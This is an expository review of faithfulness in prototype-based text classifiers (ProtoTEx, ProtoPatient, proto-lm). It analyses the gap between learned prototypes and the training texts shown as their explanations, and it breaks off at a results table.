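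Koulogeorge and colleagues later observed that researchers building text models had adopted ProtoPNet's argument without the architecture that supports it. In ProtoPNet, the prototype and the encoding of the displayed patch are the same vector, so if the prototype is directly linked to the prediction, the patch's encoding is too. Koulogeorge and colleagues also criticized ranking prototypes by distance alone, which ignores the class weights.

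### ProtoPatient starts from the average patient

Doctors often think of similar patients they have seen when they consider a diagnosis. *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2022) presents ProtoPatient, a model designed to imitate this. It reads the note written when a patient enters hospital and scores 1,266 possible diagnoses. The dataset has 48,745 intensive care notes, with an average of 11 diagnoses each.

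A single encoding of such a note would mix all of its conditions together. ProtoPatient therefore computes one encoding per diagnosis, using label-wise attention. For diagnosis $c$ it learns a vector $w_c$, compares it with the vector $g_j$ of each token (a word or piece of a word), and takes a weighted sum:

$$s_{cj} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(g_j \cdot w_c), \qquad v_c = \sum_j s_{cj}\, g_j .$$

Tokens that matter for pneumonia thus dominate the pneumonia encoding and may barely count in the one for diabetes. Each diagnosis has one prototype $u_c$, and its score is $\sigma(-\lVert v_c - u_c\rVert)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the score rises as the distance falls. The model has no table of class weights, and the only prototype that influences a diagnosis's score is its own.

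Each prototype starts as the mean of the encodings of all training notes with its diagnosis. Starting from the mean halved the number of training steps compared with a random start. Gradient descent then moves the prototype because, according to van Aken and colleagues, not all documents are equally representative of a class. No later step replaces the prototype with the encoding of a real patient's note.

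To justify a prediction, the system retrieves the training notes closest to the prototype. Van Aken and colleagues propose also showing each note's distance from the prototype and retrieving the farthest notes as examples of atypical cases. A single distance means little, but comparing several would at least show whether the nearest patient is much closer than the rest. ProtoTEx explanations include neither distances nor atypical examples.

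The paper goes further when it describes the retrieved patients as ones "that have led to a certain decision". Its sample output, for a man struck from behind by a bicycle, pairs phrases from his note with phrases from earlier notes under the words "similar to". It pairs his coma score of 9 with a score of 10, and his several episodes of vomiting with another patient's multiple episodes. The model condenses the man's note into one vector for the diagnosis and measures that vector's distance to $u_c$. It doesn't compare the paired phrases, and the earlier notes are used only after the score is final. Van Aken and colleagues tested the faithfulness of the highlighted words in the new note, but not that of the retrieved patients.

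They list having only one prototype per diagnosis as a limitation, because most diagnoses present in more than one way. If the encodings for a disease form two groups, a prototype near the overall mean lies between them, perhaps where there are no patients. The nearest note then belongs to one of the groups or to an unusual patient in the middle. Either way, the doctor reads one coherent case history, with no sign of the other form of the disease.

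Van Aken and colleagues suggest adding more prototypes and letting clinicians directly define certain patients as prototypical. If the system used such a patient's encoding as the prototype, the vector would again represent an actual patient's text. They propose this so that doctors can modify a trained model, not to correct its explanations.

### proto-lm assigns a text to each vector

Xie and colleagues gave each class many prototypes, up to 700 in their experiments on film reviews. Their encoder is a language model followed by token attention. A small network computes a score $\nu_t$ from the vector $h_t$ of each token, and the encoding is the weighted sum

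$$S_i = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(\nu_t)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\nu_{t'})} .$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ are also used to highlight words in the displayed text. Because they depend only on the text, a review that captions two prototypes has the same words highlighted for both, so the highlighting cannot show what makes the review resemble one prototype in particular.

Besides the classification error, the loss has a cohesion term and a separation term:

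$$L_{coh} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{far}_K(i)} \lVert S_i - p_j\rVert^2, \qquad L_{sep} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{near}_K(i)} \lVert S_i - p_j\rVert^2 .$$

For each training text $i$, the cohesion term pulls the $K$ farthest prototypes of its own class, $\text{far}_K(i)$, closer to it. The separation term pushes away the $K$ nearest prototypes of other classes, $\text{near}_K(i)$. On the seven main tasks, these two terms made up between 70% and 90% of the total weight in the best settings.

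Unlike ProtoTEx's $L_{p1}$, neither term encourages a prototype to lie near any particular text. For example, if $K$ equals the number of prototypes in a class, every text pulls equally on every prototype of its class, and cohesion is lowest when all of those prototypes sit at the mean of the class's encodings. The classification error and separation also affect where the prototypes end up, but cohesion itself draws them towards an average and, when $K$ is large, towards each other.

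After training, Xie and colleagues find a text for each prototype $p_j$ of class $c$. In slightly tidied notation, their equation 7 reads

$$\text{Text of } p_j \;\leftarrow\; \underset{S_i:\; y_i = c}{\arg\min}\; \lVert S_i - p_j\rVert^2 .$$

The left-hand side of Xie and colleagues' formula is "Text of $p_j$", whereas ProSeNet's is $p_j$ itself. But in an appendix they describe their step as projection, which they call a well-studied and established technique. Their references for it include ProtoPNet, ProtoTEx and ProtoPatient. Only ProtoPNet, of these three, changes the vector. Labelling could therefore seem as well established as projection.

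The condition $y_i = c$ limits the search to texts of the prototype's own class. ProtoPNet has the same restriction, but it replaces the prototype with the chosen patch, so the prototype becomes an actual example of its class. In proto-lm the restriction affects only the caption, which can leave out a closer text from another class.

A prototype for "positive" might lie at distance 1 from a positive film review and 0.4 from a negative one. The search skips the negative review and returns the positive one as the prototype's caption. Proto-lm computes similarity by inverting the distance, so a new review with the same encoding as the caption would have similarity 1, and one with the same encoding as the negative review would have similarity 2.5. The prototype would therefore add two and a half times as much to the "positive" score of the second new review as to that of the first. A search over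 all classes would have found the negative review, and the developers could have seen that the prototype lay near texts of both classes or that the review was mislabeled.

Separation makes such cases less likely but can't prevent them all. They should be most common where classes overlap, as in SST5, a set of film-review sentences with five grades from very negative to very positive. Proto-lm classified between 55% and 58% of the SST5 test sentences correctly, depending on the encoder, about the same as the language models without prototypes.

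### Twenty prototypes, seventeen texts

Das and colleagues noticed that their search could return the same few sentences repeatedly. They took the five nearest training sentences for each of the 20 prototypes, which could have given 100 different sentences. One version of the model gave only 17, so each sentence appeared on average in about six of the 20 lists. Because there were fewer sentences than prototypes, some prototypes must have shared their single nearest sentence.

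They corrected this with instance normalisation, which rescales the distances by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The count rose to 88 sentences, almost all of which were close to only one prototype. The macro-F1 score also rose, from 0.69 to 0.75.

For Das and colleagues the repetition was a problem of usefulness, because people learn little from seeing the same examples for every prototype. It is also a problem of faithfulness. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be different prototypes that share a text with encoding $s$. By the triangle inequality,

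$$\lVert p_1 - p_2\rVert \;\le\; \lVert p_1 - s\rVert + \lVert p_2 - s\rVert ,$$

so at least one of the two faithfulness gaps is half the distance between the prototypes or more. The text has only one encoding and can match at most one of them.

The resulting explanation can contradict itself. For example, if a text at (0, 0) is the caption for two prototypes at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a new review at (1, 0) scores 1 on the first prototype and 0.02 on the second under the similarity $\exp(-d^2)$. The explanation therefore presents the review as both identical to the text and almost nothing like it. It doesn't show the review's similarity to the text's actual encoding, which is 0.37.

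Two prototypes may also share a text because they lie at almost the same point. The caption may then be accurate for both, but one of the prototypes is redundant. The count of 17 does not show how often either situation occurred. The count of 88 also does not show that the captions are good, since 20 prototypes could each have their own nearest sentences and still lie far from all of them.

Xie and colleagues found the same problem with proto-lm. They trained models with 1,000 prototypes, 500 for each of two classes, on two sets of film reviews, and tried seven values of $K$ from 1 to 500. The proportion of prototypes whose text no other prototype shared was highest at $K=1$ and dropped significantly as $K$ grew. They suggest that prototypes are harder to keep distinct when each text draws many of them closer. At $K=500$ each text draws all the prototypes of its class closer, the extreme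 case described above.

Accuracy rose slightly as more prototypes shared the same nearest training text. Xie and colleagues infer that a model can be accurate without having unique prototypes, and they call the result a minor trade-off between interpretability and performance. Accuracy is a poor indicator of this duplication because the model doesn't use these texts to classify. A developer who chooses $K$ by accuracy alone may therefore get many prototypes with the same text.

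Their appendix also contains an early measurement of the faithfulness gap. It plots the normalised distance between prototypes and the encodings of their texts, averaged over all prototypes. The distance for Proto-lm was about the same as with ProtoTEx's training procedure and much smaller than for a model trained with ProtoPNet's loss. But that model left out ProtoPNet's projection step, which would have reduced the distance to zero. Xie and colleagues used the average to rank training methods and did not examine what the remaining distance meant for the explanations. In 2025, all three were among the researchers who took up that question for individual prototypes.

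### The case for leaving the vector in place

A prototype could reasonably represent a group of texts instead of a single one. Das and colleagues say their prototypes represent "latent clusters of training examples", and Xie and colleagues describe theirs similarly. On this view, the nearest text is one example from the cluster, and moving the prototype onto it would give that example too much importance.

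There is good mathematical support for this in one special case. If a prototype $p$ is exactly the mean of the encodings $s_1, \dots, s_k$, then for any new text $x$

$$\lVert f(x) - p\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \lVert f(x) - s_i\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \lVert s_i - p\rVert^2 .$$

The last term does not depend on $x$, so comparing the new text with the prototype amounts to comparing it with every member of the cluster and averaging the results. Every member counts equally in the decision, so a reader who sees only the nearest one sees a small and possibly untypical part of the comparison. A ProtoPatient prototype fits this description at the start of training, but not after gradient descent moves it.

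Das and colleagues offer a more general version, which Xie and colleagues repeat almost step for step. They treat prototype $j$ as a probability distribution over all training texts, in which text $i$ has the weight

$$\pi_i^j = \frac{z_j}{d_i^j},$$

where $d_i^j$ is its distance from the prototype and $z_j$ makes the weights add up to 1. A text twice as far away gets half the weight. This is soft clustering, in which every text belongs to every cluster to some degree.

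The formula gives the nearest text very little weight. If one of ProtoTEx's roughly 14,900 training sentences were ten times closer to a prototype than every other sentence, its weight would still be only about 0.07%. The weight approaches 100% only as the sentence's distance approaches zero, as happens with projection. The soft-clustering account therefore justifies describing a prototype by many texts, not by one, but ProtoTEx's explanations showed users one text per prototype. The distribution $\pi$ is also the researchers' interpretation, and the model never computes it, using only the distance to the prototype and the class weights.

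Xie and colleagues also report a result that may mean prototypes don't act as clusters at all. With RoBERTa-large, accuracy generally rose until there were about 1,000 prototypes, then levelled off or improved only slightly. They connect this with the encoder's 1,024 dimensions, and say that prototypes beyond that number capture no further useful features. But a text's position can also be determined from its distances to about as many suitably placed points as there are dimensions, even if none of those points is near the text. Prototypes could work this way, much as navigation satellites locate a distant receiver. If some do, the text nearest to such a prototype has little bearing on what the prototype contributes. The levelling-off is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

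In their limitations section, Xie and colleagues also make the practical argument that techniques for visualising image prototypes, such as upsampling, do not transfer to language embeddings, so researchers depend on nearby training examples to put prototypes into words. This is true of upsampling, the enlargement step behind ProtoPNet's crops, because a single vector for a whole text has no grid to enlarge. But replacing a vector with the encoding of a real example requires no picture, and both ProSeNet and Proto-Trex had already done it with text. The proto-lm paper discusses Proto-Trex, but for the design of its loss.

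Some researchers came to treat closeness to a training text as enough to make a prototype interpretable. In *Robust Text Classification*, Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) tested prototype classifiers on texts with misspellings, synonyms and paraphrases. They call the term that draws each prototype towards its closest training text the "interpretability loss", and write that it "ensures that the prototypes are interpretable". When they removed it from a BART-based model, performance on altered texts fell, most of all where synonyms had replaced words. That is a good reason to keep the term, whatever it does for explanations. But the result does not show how close a prototype has to be before its nearest text describes it, and Sourati and colleagues left the analysis of interpretability to future work.

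## 2025: the mismatch between prototype and text is measured

In May 2025, at a workshop on negative results in language processing, Koulogeorge and colleagues argued against labelling prototypes with their nearest training texts. They criticised ProtoTEx, ProtoPatient and proto-lm, although three of the four researchers had built proto-lm themselves. They argued that a text cannot explain a model's computation if the text's encoding plays no part in it, and they measured how far the prototypes lay from the texts meant to describe them.

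### The argument from the formula

A logit is computed from the input's encoding, the prototypes and the class weights, but not from the encoding of the displayed text. Koulogeorge and colleagues therefore conclude that an explanation built on that text is unfaithful.

They call this an axiomatic evaluation. They take from ProtoPNet a condition that a faithful prototype model has to meet, that each prototype equals the encoding of a training example, and show that the text models violate it. They chose this method over scoring explanations because, in their view, no existing metric could judge a whole training text offered as an explanation. Earlier tests of prototype models had scored highlighted words or pixels in the input, which doesn't establish whether the prototype itself was correctly described. They think the lack of a suitable metric helped the problem to spread.

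One earlier test seemed to be an exception. Xie and colleagues had claimed faithfulness for proto-lm on the basis of two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which other researchers had designed for highlighted words. If $r$ is the set of highlighted words in an input $x$, and $m(x)_j$ is the model's output for class $j$, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j .$$

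A large drop after deleting the words suggests that the model relied on them. A small drop when only those words remain suggests that they were nearly enough for the prediction. Xie and colleagues deleted or kept prototypes in the final layer instead of words in the input. The 2025 paper rejects that experiment because it tests whether the prototype vectors matter, and the user never sees them.

The argument from the formula shows only that the architecture doesn't guarantee an accurate caption, not that any particular caption is inaccurate. If a text's encoding lay a billionth of a unit from the prototype, the model still wouldn't use it in the computation, but similarities calculated from it would normally be correct to many decimal places. Koulogeorge and colleagues seem to accept that faithfulness is a matter of degree, since in an appendix they call ProtoPatient more faithful than the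 other two models because its prototypes lie closer to their texts. If taking part in the computation were the only criterion, all three models would be equally unfaithful.

### What the researchers measured

The faithfulness gap of prototype $p_j$ is the distance that remains after the search for its nearest text:

$$g_j = \lVert p_j - f(x_{i^*(j)}) \rVert .$$

Koulogeorge and colleagues computed the gap between each prototype and its nearest training text for every prototype in proto-lm and ProtoTEx. They used two datasets, SST5 (film-review sentences with five grades) and HoC (scientific literature sorted into 11 classes according to the hallmarks of cancer). The gap was greater than zero for every prototype in both models.

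The gaps between the prototypes and the displayed texts show that the texts are not the prototypes themselves. This is expected, because neither model uses projection. Even a model whose displayed texts described its prototypes very well would have gaps. The size of the gaps is more informative, but it is hard to interpret, as ProtoPatient illustrates.

ProtoPatient had a smaller gap than the other two models, and Koulogeorge and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is that its loss contains only the classification error, with no terms that cluster or separate prototypes. This explanation is plausible for proto-lm, whose separation term pushes prototypes away from texts of other classes. It fits ProtoTEx less well, because one of ProtoTEx's extra terms pulls each prototype towards its nearest text, which should shrink the gap.

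Their other guess is that ProtoPatient benefits from starting each prototype at the mean of its class's encodings. This has some mathematical support. The average squared distance between two random texts from a class is twice the average squared distance from a text to the class mean, so a prototype at the mean is closer to a typical text than typical texts are to each other. This makes the gap small, but any one text may still describe the mean poorly.

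The gaps may also differ because the models measure distance in different spaces. ProtoPatient compresses its encodings to a third of the language model's original dimensions. If every coordinate contributed equally to distance and the compression dropped two thirds of them, all distances, including the gap, would shrink by a factor of about 1.7, but the captions would fit no better. The actual compression is a learned layer, so the effect could be larger or smaller. The paper does not distinguish between these explanations, and comparing raw gaps between models cannot do so.

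### A gap that reverses a decision

A small example with made-up numbers shows the effect a gap can have. A classifier has one prototype for class A at (1, 0) and one for class B at (−1, 0). Similarity at distance $d$ is $\exp(-d^2)$, and each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. The text nearest to A's prototype is encoded at (1, 0.8) and the text nearest to B's at (−1, −0.1), so the gaps are 0.8 and 0.1. A new input is encoded at (0.1, −0.6).

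| Point compared with the input | Position | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype of class A | (1, 0) | 1.08 | 0.310 |
| Text shown for A | (1, 0.8) | 1.66 | 0.063 |
| Prototype of class B | (−1, 0) | 1.25 | 0.208 |
| Text shown for B | (−1, −0.1) | 1.21 | 0.232 |

The model scores A at 0.310 and B at 0.208, so it predicts A. Replacing the prototypes with the texts' encodings would change the scores to 0.063 and 0.232, and the model would predict B. The explanation given to the user is that the input was assigned to A because it was more like A's text than B's, but in the model's own space it is more like B's text.

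A's caption causes the reversal. Replacing only B's prototype with its caption would give scores of 0.310 and 0.232 and leave the decision unchanged. Replacing only A's would give 0.063 and 0.208 and reverse the decision. One badly placed caption can therefore mislead a reader even when the others are good, and averaging the gap over all prototypes would hide it.

### How much harm a gap can do

There is a limit to the error. Let $z$ be the encoding of an input, $p$ a prototype, $s$ the encoding of its text and $g$ the gap between them. Going from $z$ to $s$ by way of $p$ can't be shorter than going directly, so $\lVert z-s\rVert \le \lVert z-p\rVert + g$. The same reasoning with $p$ and $s$ exchanged gives $\lVert z-p\rVert \le \lVert z-s\rVert + g$. Together,

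$$\big|\, \lVert z-s\rVert - \lVert z-p\rVert \,\big| \le g .$$

By the triangle inequality, a gap of $g$ changes the distance to any input by at most $g$. In the illustration, the distance for class A changed by 0.58, within the limit of 0.8, and the distance for class B changed by 0.04, within the limit of 0.1.

How a change in distance affects the score depends on the similarity function. The curve $\exp(-d^2)$ is steepest at a distance of about 0.71, where its slope is about 0.86 in magnitude, so a gap of $g$ between a prototype and its displayed text changes the similarity by at most about $0.86\,g$. ProtoTEx passes the distance itself to the final layer, so the limit is $g$. Proto-lm uses the inverse of the distance, so even a modest gap can change the similarity greatly. For example, an input at distance 0.5 from a prototype has similarity 2. With a gap of 0.4, its distance from the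 displayed text can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives a similarity between 10 and 1.1. If the gap is as large as the input's distance from the prototype, the similarity to the text has no upper limit.

For the decision, what matters is the margin between the predicted class $a$ and a rival class $b$, meaning the difference between their logits. With the similarity $\exp(-d^2)$, putting every text's encoding in the place of its prototype changes that margin by at most

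$$0.86 \sum_j \lvert W_{a,j} - W_{b,j}\rvert\, g_j .$$

If the margin is larger than this sum for every rival class, the decision cannot flip. ProtoPNet's theorem about projection gives a similar guarantee for its own similarity function. In the illustration, the sum is 0.77 and the margin is 0.10, so the inequality does not rule out a flip.

But a margin below the limit doesn't mean that the decision would flip. The limit assumes the worst case, in which every gap points in the most harmful direction, and it grows with each prototype added to the sum. Research on image classifiers suggests how loose such limits can become. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* takes some known distances between parts of an image and prototypes, and uses the triangle inequality to bound the remaining distances. The method adds known distances until the prediction is certain.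 On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, this took 8.7 distances on average. On the 200 bird species it took more than 10,600, and for birds that the network misclassified it took all 98,000.

The explanation can be inaccurate even when replacing the prototypes with their nearest texts doesn't change the decision. In the illustration, an input at (1, −0.6) goes to class A with either set of points, but its similarity to A's prototype is 0.70 and its similarity to A's text is only 0.14. A user who takes the text for the prototype therefore overestimates the input's similarity to the text by a factor of five.

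### Why the size of a gap means little by itself

A gap has no natural unit. Multiplying all of ProtoTEx's encodings and prototypes by ten and dividing all its class weights by ten leaves every logit unchanged, because the smaller weights cancel the tenfold growth in distances. The captions also stay the same, but each gap becomes ten times as large. Real encoders also work on very different scales from toy examples. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that most of BERT's sentence vectors had a length of about 14. A gap of 1 may be minor at that scale, but in the illustration above it is half the distance between the two prototypes.

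Comparing the gap between a prototype and its nearest text with the usual distance between texts helps show whether the gap is large. The comparison is harder to interpret in high-dimensional spaces, where distances tend to be nearly equal. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points from a normal distribution. In 300 dimensions, none was below 20 and most were around 25. A prototype at the centre of these points would be about 17 (the square root of 300) from a typical point. Its gap would be smaller than any of the measured distances, but the nearest point would be only slightly nearer than thousands of others and would represent the prototype hardly any better. The distances from the prototype to the other texts therefore matter as well as the distances between texts.

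Direction matters too. The exact relationship between the two distances is

$$\lVert z-s\rVert^2 = \lVert z-p\rVert^2 + g^2 - 2\,(z-p)\cdot(s-p),$$

where the dot stands for the inner product, which is zero for perpendicular vectors. If the gap runs perpendicular to every direction in which inputs differ from the prototype, the last term vanishes. The text is then farther from everything, but it ranks inputs in the same order as the prototype does.

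Suppose that all inputs in the two-prototype illustration lie on the horizontal axis. If the texts are at (1, 5) and (−1, 5), each gap is 5, yet replacing the prototypes with the texts' encodings would not change any decision, because both similarities shrink by the same factor. If the texts are instead at (1.05, 0) and (−0.95, 0), each gap is only 0.05. An input at (0.01, 0) is slightly closer to A's prototype (0.99 against 1.01) but closer to B's text (0.96 against 1.04). The smaller gap changes this decision because the input is almost equally far from both prototypes and the gap lies along the direction that separates the classes.

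### How a nearest text comes to mislead

One cause of the mismatch is a prototype that lies between clusters of texts, as could happen in ProtoPatient with two forms of one disease. Suppose complaints about prices cluster at (−3, 0), complaints about noise cluster at (3, 0), and training leaves a prototype at (0.1, 0). The nearest text is about noise, so it becomes the prototype's caption. But the prototype is 2.9 from the noise complaints and 3.1 from the price complaints, so it responds to both almost equally. If training had left it at (−0.1, 0), the caption would have been about prices, though the model would have behaved almost the same. The clusters may even belong to different classes, a risk that Koulogeorge and colleagues raise for ProtoTEx because it doesn't assign its prototypes to classes beforehand.

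High dimensions produce another kind of misleading caption. In many such spaces a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which introduces software for finding them, also describes their opposite, antihubs, which never turn up as anyone's neighbour. To see where hubs come from, let $\mu$ be the mean of all the encodings. The squared distance between a text $s$ and a prototype $p$ is

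$$\lVert s-p\rVert^2 = \lVert s-\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert p-\mu\rVert^2 - 2\,(s-\mu)\cdot(p-\mu).$$

The middle term is the same for every text, and the last term is often small because two unrelated directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The search then tends to return the text with the smallest first term, which is the text closest to the mean, almost regardless of where the prototype is. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* points out that such a point can be the nearest neighbour of many others while still being far from all of them.

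Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014), in *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*, studied a procedure much like captioning a prototype. They trained a mapping from English word vectors into a space of 200,000 Italian words, and took the nearest Italian word as the translation. For 1,500 test words, they counted how often each Italian word appeared among the 20 nearest neighbours. The most frequent word appeared 57 or 40 times, depending on how they had trained the mapping, compared with at most 11 times when they searched with the vectors of real Italian words. Many of the hubs, the words that appeared unusually often, were junk. For example, the nearest "word" to the mapped vector for "backwardness" was the date 11/09/2002, which was among the 20 nearest neighbours of 110 English words.

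A learned prototype, like a mapped vector, isn't the vector of any item in the collection being searched. Its nearest neighbour may therefore be a hub more often than a real text's is, though Dinu and colleagues didn't test prototypes. Hubs could be one reason ProtoTEx's many prototypes have few distinct nearest texts between them. But hubs aren't inevitable. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) measures them by how lopsided the neighbour counts are. In simulated data with many dimensions, scaling every vector to the same length reduced this measure from 11.62 to 0.37. A classifier's encodings may also vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, which would weaken the tendency to form hubs.

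Dinu and colleagues reduced the problem by reversing the search. They chose the Italian word for which the vector ranked highest among the word's own neighbours, rather than the word nearest to the vector. With 5,000 training pairs, the share of correct translations rose from 30.3% to 37.7%. The same method could give prototypes more varied captions, but it could not reduce the gap, because the nearest text already has the smallest one. Captions also can't be checked against a reference work, the way translations can be checked against a dictionary.

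The remaining cause, content that the encoding leaves out, does not affect the gap. The encoder of a sentiment classifier might turn "our waiter forgot the soup twice" and "the parcel arrived broken" into almost the same vector, because both are complaints and nothing else about them affects the task. If that vector is the prototype, both sentences have a gap close to zero, but the first will make a reader think of restaurants and the second of deliveries.

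### Earlier warnings from neurons and prompts

Researchers had already run into these problems when they used texts to interpret other kinds of vectors. To find out what individual neurons in BERT represent, Bolukbasi and colleagues encoded 624,712 sentences from four sources and looked at the ten sentences in a source that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking out or handing over objects. Looking at any one of these sources alone would have given a clear and convincing interpretation, but a different one each time.

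Two people independently judged each set of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's space, but in only 14% of randomly drawn sets. The sentences for an arbitrary direction were thus as coherent as those for a real neuron, so the 80% figure is weak evidence that neurons have meanings. Across the four sources, each neuron had about 2.5 different patterns on average.

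Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to what they call local semantic coherence. BERT places sentences with similar content close together, so the top few sentences for any direction tend to come from the same cluster and resemble each other. Their shared pattern therefore reflects the cluster rather than the neuron. The researchers also considered whether a few unusual sentences could explain the result, since the most distant 1% of the Quora questions supplied 48% of all top activations. But the illusion persisted after they removed those questions.

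A neuron's top sentences lie far out along a direction, whereas a prototype's nearest texts surround a point. Prototype models also usually take their captions from their training data, so an interpretation that holds only for that kind of text may be good enough while the inputs stay similar. But local coherence affects both neurons and prototypes. If the five texts nearest to a prototype all complain about slow service, that may be because such complaints lie close to one another. Their agreement is weak evidence that the prototype is about slow service, particularly if it is far from all five.

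Researchers have since applied the idea of an interpretability illusion to other methods. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) warns that studying a simplified version of a model can lead to misleading conclusions. In the same year, Makelov and colleagues argued that some methods for locating information inside a network can also create illusions. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that their definition of an illusion is too broad, because it would include even intuitive and desirable explanations. A rule that counts every caption with a non-zero gap as unfaithful is open to a similar objection, because it would include the texts at (1, 5) and (−1, 5), which give the right decision for every input on the axis.

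Evidence about continuous prompts is closer to the case of prototypes, because these prompts are also learned vectors that researchers put into words by finding the nearest match. A continuous prompt is a series of vectors placed before the input and trained so that an unchanged language model performs a task. To read the prompt, researchers replace each vector with the word whose embedding matches it best. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) asked whether the resulting words have to be related to the task.

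They trained prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks, adding a term to the loss that pulled each prompt towards a text they had chosen. They used 62 texts, all irrelevant to the task being trained, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences.

| Task | Accuracy without a target text | Accuracy with an irrelevant target text | Word overlap between the prompt as read and the target |
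|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two grades | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer sought | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, even though its words read as an instruction to combine two facts into a conclusion. Prompts whose words accurately described their task did no better than prompts whose words were irrelevant to it, and both fell short of unrestricted prompts by about 1.5% on average. So neither a sensible reading nor high accuracy is evidence that the words describe what the vectors do.

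Khashabi and colleagues explain part of this geometrically. Each word is the nearest match for infinitely many vectors in a region of the space, so all of those vectors read as the same word. Likewise, a training text is the caption for any prototype that falls in its region. The researchers also describe the risk that a developer could deliberately hide discrimination by showing customers a harmless reading of a prompt that discriminates when it ranks job applicants.

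The researchers steered each prompt towards a misleading text, so the experiment shows that misleading prompts exist and are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces them. The other part of their explanation, that later layers can turn a slight difference between a vector and its nearest word into a large difference in behaviour, applies to prompts because they enter the network before its first layer. In their tests on two-grade film reviews, the loss of accuracy from an irrelevant target text fell from 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% with the largest. It doesn't apply to prototypes, which enter after the encoder has finished and affect the output only through their distance from the input's encoding. With ProtoTEx's distances or the similarity $\exp(-d^2)$, the triangle inequality therefore limits how badly a text with a small gap from the prototype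 can misstate the prototype's contribution.

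## 2025: the repair, which moves the prototype onto its text, and what it costs

After measuring the mismatch, Koulogeorge and colleagues proposed a two-part repair called Faithful Alignment. Faithful Projection moves each trained prototype onto its nearest text, the step that ProtoTEx, ProtoPatient and proto-lm had left out. Faithful Retrieval changes how the model selects which prototypes to show the user. The repair eliminates the mismatch, but it made some of the models much less accurate, and the retrieval rule goes wrong for one of them.

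### The two formulas

Let $S_i$ be the encoding $f(x_i)$ of training text $i$. Once training has finished, Faithful Projection overwrites every prototype:

$$p_j \leftarrow \underset{S_i}{\arg\min}\; \lVert S_i - p_j\rVert^2 \qquad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, m .$$

The repair finds each prototype's nearest training text with the same search these models already used to find captions, then moves the prototype's vector onto that text's vector. For proto-lm, the search still covers only texts of the prototype's own class, so a "positive" prototype always moves to a positive text. ProtoTEx does not restrict the search by class.

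Faithful Retrieval applies when the model has predicted a class $\hat c$ and the explanation has room for $k$ texts. It selects

$$\text{the } k \text{ prototypes with the largest } W_{\hat c, j}\, M_j, \qquad \text{where } W_{c,j} > 0 \text{ for every } c \text{ and } j .$$

Ranking by the product corrects the earlier practice of ranking by distance alone. The condition on the weights is meant to prevent what Koulogeorge and colleagues call negative reasoning, in which a model picks one class because the input doesn't look like another. Their implementation also allows weights of zero. They set proto-lm's negative weights to zero after training, and pass ProtoTEx's weights through a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zeros. ProtoPatient has no class weights, so this part of the repair doesn't change its predictions.

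Deleting negative weights sounds drastic, but in proto-lm it can be harmless. Suppose every prototype has weight $w$ for its own class and $-v$ for all others. Let $A_c$ be the sum of the input's similarities to the prototypes of class $c$, and $A$ the sum over all prototypes. Then

$$\text{logit of class } c = w A_c - v(A - A_c) = (w+v)\,A_c - vA .$$

The term $vA$ is the same for every class, so the model predicts the class with the largest $A_c$ with or without the negative weights. Removing them brings the logits closer together and makes the model less confident, but doesn't change any decision. Real class weights are uneven, so removing the negative ones may change some decisions.

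### The text is true of a new model

Faithful Projection discards the old vector without determining what it encoded. This produces a different classifier, for which the text accurately describes what the model compares with the input. In the earlier example of a gap that reverses a decision, the projected model would assign the input to class B, and B's text could correctly explain that decision. It would still be unclear why the original model chose A.

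This matters most for models already in use. Projecting the prototypes changes the model, so it makes only future suggestions easier to explain. It can't tell a hospital why its system suggested a certain diagnosis last month. Developers who want accurate captions therefore have to project the prototypes before they deploy the model, and then test the projected version.

Comparing accuracy doesn't show how much the model has changed. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on up to 20% of them if they make their mistakes on different inputs. Koulogeorge and colleagues give the accuracy of both versions but not how often the two versions agree.

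They also don't measure whether the explanations got better. The faithfulness gap can't serve as evidence, because projection makes it zero by definition. They point out that comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two measures they had rejected for proto-lm, would make sense for a repaired model, because removing a prototype from the final layer would remove the encoding of the text that the user sees. They left the experiment out because the unrepaired model would give no meaningful baseline.

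The image networks that Hoffmann and colleagues tested had projected prototypes, but their similarity scores still depended on compression traces that viewers could not see. This conflicts with the claim by Koulogeorge and colleagues that projection aligns explanations "completely" with the model's reasoning.

### Accuracy with and without the repair

Koulogeorge and colleagues tested the repair on five tasks: SST5, HoC, SST2 (film-review sentences with two grades), QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and RTE (whether one text follows from another). They combined each type of prototype model with up to five language models as encoders, which gave 59 comparisons. All changes below are in percentage points.

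| Model | Average change | Largest loss | Largest gain |
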